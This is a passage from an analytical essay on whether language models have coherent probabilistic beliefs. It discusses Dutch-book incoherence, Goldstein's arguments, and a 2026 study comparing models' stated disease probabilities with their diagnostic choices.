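| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always writes its most probable answer, it writes 30% for A and 40% for B. It also writes 30% for "A or B", because hypotheses 2 and 3 both give that number and together have a probability of 0.6. The written answers are incoherent, even though each hypothesis and the token probabilities are coherent. If the answers are prices for tickets that pay $100, a bookmaker can sell tickets on A and B to the model for $70 in total and buy a ticket on "A or B" from it for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses $40.

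Choices can be incoherent in the same way. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking ABC and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.6. This is the voting paradox that Betz and Richardson used to explain incoherent beliefs. Someone could take the model through this cycle repeatedly, charging a small fee for each swap, which philosophers call a money pump.

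A person unsure about the three hypotheses would average them. This gives 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is coherent. Goldstein doubts that a next-word predictor would do this. Its training rewards it for matching the variety of answers in human text, and a common adjustment discourages extreme predictions, so it should spread its probability over several numbers.

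That claim is about what training tends to produce. The architecture allows a network to compute the average and give nearly all its probability to the answer "21%". Goldstein recognises this possibility but thinks it conflicts with accurate text prediction. He sets aside the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, although this training can reward accurate forecasts instead of typical ones.

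His example also suggests a way to test whether this mechanism causes the observed contradictions. Averaging all the numbers the model might write, weighted by their token probabilities, gives 21%, 25% and 46% again, so averaging should remove any incoherence that arises in the way Goldstein describes. Averaging repeated answers, as Andrews and Sarkar did, is a weak test when a model nearly always gives the same answer, so one would have to average over the token probabilities directly. However, Qwen's first-token probabilities already violate semantic coherence, so Goldstein's mechanism can't be the cause of their contradictions.

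As a claim about ideal rationality, Goldstein's conclusion would hold even if a model's errors were tiny. It matters more if the errors are large enough to cast doubt on whether models have beliefs at all. Many philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. People are incoherent too, but Goldstein argues that we can explain most of what they do as the pursuit of goals, disturbed by noise or particular biases. He thinks token probabilities explain a language model's behaviour better than beliefs and desires do.

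This argument is weaker than it seems. We could also predict what someone does from a complete description of their neurons, but it would still be useful to say that they took an umbrella because they expected rain. The value of ascribing beliefs to a model depends on whether they let us predict its behaviour with much less information than the token probabilities contain.

### One agent per conversation, or one inside the network

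Goldstein considers two ways a model might still be an agent. One is that each conversation could contain its own agent. If the model's probabilities for A and B are already in the context, it can add them to get the probability of "A or B", so his argument for incoherence does not apply. This agrees with the experiments that asked related questions together.

But he also asks whether such an agent really has coherent beliefs. Someone might have circular preferences and still avoid a money pump by always sticking to their earlier choices. Their behaviour would look coherent because the first choices constrain the later ones. Asking a language model the same questions in different orders, as in the rain example, would help to show whether its answers look coherent for the same reason.

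The other possibility is that an agent is hidden in the network. Goldstein imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can set the token probabilities but can't control which words the program picks. This person could have coherent beliefs even though the resulting bets are incoherent.

Goldstein doubts that the probabilities researchers have found inside real models are beliefs of this kind. A belief combines with desires to produce an action, as when someone takes an umbrella because they think it will probably rain and they dislike getting wet. He argues that a program that samples likely words does not combine beliefs and desires in this way. A network could in principle calculate expected utilities in its layers before it produces its token probabilities, though Goldstein thinks the resulting actions would still be incoherent. Researchers can measure whether a model's choices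 depend on its stated probabilities.

### Do stated beliefs match choices?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. It is hard to tell whether the two answers are consistent, because nobody knows a model's utility function. If a model gives a probability of 30% and still diagnoses the disease, its utility function may rank a missed case as much worse than a false alarm.

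They therefore looked for conditions that hold whatever the utilities are. They also allowed for some randomness in the choices. Their "near-rational" agent picks the probabilities λₐ of its possible actions a to maximise

Σ λₐ × EU(a) − C(λ)

where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a and C is a penalty that can keep the agent from always taking the best action. With one common choice of C, if there are two actions and the expected utility of one is 1 unit higher, the agent takes it 73% of the time.

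A Bayesian agent uses the patient's description only to form a belief about the disease, and bases its decision on that belief. So among patients with the same stated probability, the model's decision should carry no further information about who is ill. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses half of them. If 45% of the patients it diagnosed have the disease and only 15% of the others do, its decisions reflect information that its stated probability doesn't.

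The model's choices must also change in the right direction as its belief changes. We can give each action a number for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well, such as 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling out. The average of these numbers over the model's choices should rise with its stated probability of illness. For example, if the model takes these actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 when it assigns a 20% probability to illness, the average is 0.25. If it takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when it assigns 60%, the average is 0.65. Yamin and colleagues check whether any numbers for the actions would make the average rise, rather than assuming particular ones.

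They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 patients each and five repetitions. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions carried information about the disease beyond the stated probability, though often only a little. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by 15% on average for Llama and by 5–6% for the others. For DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the range of uncertainty included no improvement.

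The choices clearly moved in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly broke the rule in only one, Llama on the fever task. In the other six, the data were compatible with choices that rose weakly or not at all.

Yamin and colleagues interpret the extra information as a sign that a model has knowledge its stated probability doesn't convey. Rounding could also produce this extra information. A model that internally distinguishes 27% from 33% might write "30%" for both and still diagnose only the second patient. So could random variation between the two conversations. In either case, the stated probability would be an imprecise report of the belief behind the choice, which is a less serious fault than having no such belief.

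Passing both tests would show that some near-rational agent with the model's stated beliefs could have behaved the same way. It wouldn't prove that the model holds those beliefs, since a sufficiently skilled deceiver could also pass. Still, the results can count against either Goldstein or his opponents. If a model's choices had nothing to do with its stated probabilities, it would be hard to call those probabilities beliefs. In the strongest models, choices match stated probabilities fairly closely, which makes it harder to claim that the probabilities are just words.

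The same study shows that a model can let its stated probabilities guide its decisions without those probabilities being coherent, as a Bayesian agent's must be. Yamin and colleagues also ran a version of Paleka and colleagues' expected-evidence check, using further facts about each patient. The models' answers typically violated the rule behind it by much more than those of a simple statistical model trained on the correct probabilities. Models that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on this check.

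### What does "approximately Bayesian" predict?

Almost any behaviour counts as approximately Bayesian if one can freely choose the prior, the utilities and the kind of approximation. The description becomes testable when someone specifies the approximation. Zhu and Griffiths do this with the Bayesian Sampler, which predicts answers that lean towards 0.5. Qwen's first-token probabilities for the three labels erred away from 0.5. But the proposal concerned written numbers, so this result mainly shows that it doesn't extend to every readout.

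Another prediction is that more computation should bring a model closer to the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in the hard version of ProteinWorld fit this well, since it came close to the correct probabilities once it could run a simulation. Models show a similar trend across generations. Andrews cites work from 2023 in which GPT-3.5's spending choices mostly satisfied the axioms of rational choice, and other work from that year in which newer models departed less from rational choice than older ones. But models that were simply getting better at every kind of problem would show the same improvement.

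A Bayesian with little computing power should make most of its mistakes where the calculation is hard, such as in estimating the chance of an event that depends on many steps, and few where it is trivial. Yet language models give inconsistent probabilities even for a statement and its negation, mainly when asked about them in separate conversations. Those who view the model as an approximate Bayesian can reply that it can't reconcile an answer with one it has no record of giving. But a single stored estimate would have kept the answers consistent without any record, so anyone who makes this reply gives up the idea that the model carries the same credences from one conversation to the next.

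The remaining claim, that a model acts as a Bayesian agent within a single conversation, does make risky predictions. The model's later answers should follow from its earlier ones and the evidence in the prompt, the order of the questions shouldn't matter, and the same credence should explain what it says, how it bets and what it chooses. Models with a reasoning mode come close to satisfying the first prediction when the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods. When they have to supply their own, as in Twenty Questions, their updates are less reliable.
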